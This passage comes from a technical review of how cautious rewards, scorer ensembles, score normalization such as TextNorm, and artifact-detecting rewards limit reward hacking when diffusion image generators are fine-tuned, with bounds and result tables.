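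BRAID comes with a guarantee, provided that the penalty $\hat g$ is always at least as large as the error in the predicted reward $\hat r$. Let $J(p)$ be the average true reward of a model $p$ minus its KL penalty, and let $\hat J(p)$ be the same quantity with $\hat r-\hat g$ in place of the true reward. The cautious reward never exceeds the true one and falls short of it by at most $2\hat g$. Ideal tuning maximizes $\hat J$, so for any other model $p$,

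$$J(p_{\text{tuned}})\ \ge\ \hat J(p_{\text{tuned}})\ \ge\ \hat J(p)\ \ge\ J(p)-2\,\mathbb E_p[\hat g]$$

If $p$ is the starting model, tuning can lower the true reward by at most twice the average penalty on the starting model's pictures. The condition fails for the five-legged deer because even the lowest of its three scores is too high.

The gold reward in the image experiment was the LAION predictor's score, except that a picture scored zero if LLaVA did not find the requested object in it. The same predictor supplied the proxy's training labels, which makes this experiment unusually close to the text design. The table shows checkpoints from a run with the same KL penalty but an ordinary reward rather than a cautious one. The last column is calculated from the other two.

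| Checkpoint | Gold reward | Pictures without the requested object, out of 400 | Average aesthetic score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.79 | 0 | 5.79 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 0 | 6.23 |
| 2 | 6.87 | 0 | 6.87 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 50 | 7.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 389 | 7.27 |

The gold reward rose and then collapsed, almost entirely because objects were missing from the pictures. Pictures that still showed the right object had higher aesthetic scores at the last two checkpoints than at the second. The proxy was an aesthetic scorer that ignored the prompt, so neither it nor any number of copies could detect the missing objects. Cautious rewards can help here only indirectly, by keeping the generator close to familiar images.

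Both versions of BRAID still beat the ordinary reward when Uehara and colleagues used the judge to choose each method's best checkpoint, so BRAID's advantage goes beyond avoiding the final collapse. However, the same judge also rated those checkpoints. People checked how well LLaVA recognized objects in pictures of animals but did not compare the tuned generators.

No image study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained several copies of a preference scorer and measured whether they delay the decline. The closest is *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025), which trains an ensemble of reward models on different parts of its data and gives zero reward when their predictions differ too much. These models predict how well a workflow will suit a prompt without taking the finished image as input.

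Other researchers try to get similar protection from a single scorer. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) trains a reward model that predicts both a score and its own uncertainty for each partly denoised image. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), which surveys and compares uncertainty methods for text reward models, models that predict a mean and a variance capture noise in the preferences. That variance doesn't measure how unfamiliar an image is, so such a scorer can report low uncertainty even when it wrongly scores images unlike its training data.

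*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* comes closer to using an ensemble, because it creates many temporary variants of a scorer by slightly altering its weights. Ordinary tuning on HPSv2.1 raised that score but lowered other scores and visual quality, whereas tuning with the altered scorer improved all of them. But the variants stay close to one scorer, so they probably share its broader biases, such as higher scores for bright colours.

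### Adding different scorers together

A mixture of scorers can cover more qualities than any single scorer measures. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* found that picking images with several scorers generalized well across benchmarks.

The scores need a common scale before they are combined. In the apple-and-deer example from Kim and colleagues, the good picture scored 0.800 on ImageReward and 0.227 on PickScore, and the bad one scored 1.453 and 0.208. Adding the raw scores gives 1.03 for the good picture and 1.66 for the bad one. PickScore ranks the two pictures correctly, but its scores vary so little that they barely affect the sum. Under the worst-case rule, ImageReward has no influence because PickScore gives the lower number for both pictures.

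Copies of one model can have a similar problem, because preference training constrains only the gaps between scores for the same prompt. One copy may score every answer to a prompt lower than the others do. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

Choosing weights is also difficult. *Follow-Your-Preference*, which uses an ensemble to reduce reward hacking in image inpainting, reports that different weights changed the results considerably and that simple weighting schemes might make hacking worse. Putting the reward models on the same scale did not fully solve the problem, because their scores could still vary by different amounts.

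TextNorm, the method from Kim and colleagues, converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 before combining them. For a picture $x$ with prompt $c$ and similar but wrong prompts $c_1,\dots,c_m$, it calculates

$$\tilde r(x,c)=\frac{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and a picture scores 1.0 for "two dogs". If it scores 0.9 for "three dogs", the only wrong prompt, TextNorm gives it 0.73. If it scores 0.5 for the wrong prompt, TextNorm gives it 0.99. Kim and colleagues do this separately for ImageReward and PickScore, then take either the mean or the variance-penalized score.

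They measured the effect of each part on their human-labelled pictures, averaging AUROC over all prompts.

| Reward | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| PickScore, normalized with random prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore, normalized with similar prompts from a language model | 0.780 |
| The same, combined with ImageReward | 0.822 |

Combining the scorers added 0.042, while normalization added only 0.016. Most of the gain from combining scorers probably came from averaging, because the variance penalty is small. With two scorers, the variance is the square of half the gap between their scores, so normalized scores of 0.9 and 0.5 lose only 0.04 from their mean of 0.7 when $\lambda$ is 1. Kim and colleagues also tuned TextNorm's settings on the same benchmark, which may have raised its results slightly.

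TextNorm's better agreement with human labels carried over to tuning for prompt matching, but not for image quality. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on its own highest-scoring pictures, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons for matching the prompt, and image quality was about the same. They suspect that image quality fell under reinforcement learning because the annotators had mainly judged whether pictures matched their prompts. The formula suggests another reason. If ugliness lowers a picture's score equally for the right and wrong prompts, the penalty cancels out, and adding a second scorer normalized in the same way does not restore it. The human evaluation also tested only the complete method, so it doesn't isolate the ensemble's contribution.

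### Covering the missing quality

Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro on several mixtures of scorers. Tuning on HPS and the object detector together gave steadier improvements than tuning on either alone, but the images still had oversaturated colours and malformed objects.

They therefore added ArtifactReward, where the reward is the probability that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled pictures. On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures, ArtifactReward was 80% accurate, compared with 68% for ImageReward.

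The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on WISE for the 1-billion-parameter model. The four-scorer mixture comes from an earlier system, T2I-R1, and consists of HPS, the detector and two models that check the picture against the prompt.

| Rewards used in tuning | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
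| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| Four scorers | 0.337 | 0.495 | 0.568 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 |
| Four scorers and ArtifactReward | 0.344 | 0.558 | 0.520 |

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and the detector raised realism from 0.481 to 0.577. HPS and ArtifactReward did just as well without the detector, and much better than the mixture of four ordinary scorers, so what the scorers measured mattered more than how many there were. The detector still improved consistency with the prompt. Adding ArtifactReward lowered aesthetic ratings, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours.

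The 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results. GPT-4o rated its realism at 0.475 after tuning on HPS alone, 0.570 with the detector added, and 0.647 with both the detector and ArtifactReward added. GPT-4o is a reasonably independent judge because it had no part in the rewards, but people did not rate the pictures. The ratings also cover only the finished models, so they don't show whether ArtifactReward delays a decline or raises quality throughout training. ArtifactReward still preferred the flawed picture in 39 of the 202 pairs, so longer training could still exploit its errors.

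Human votes support mixtures in one case, the FLUX.2-dev model that Ban and colleagues tuned on preference scores and checklists together.
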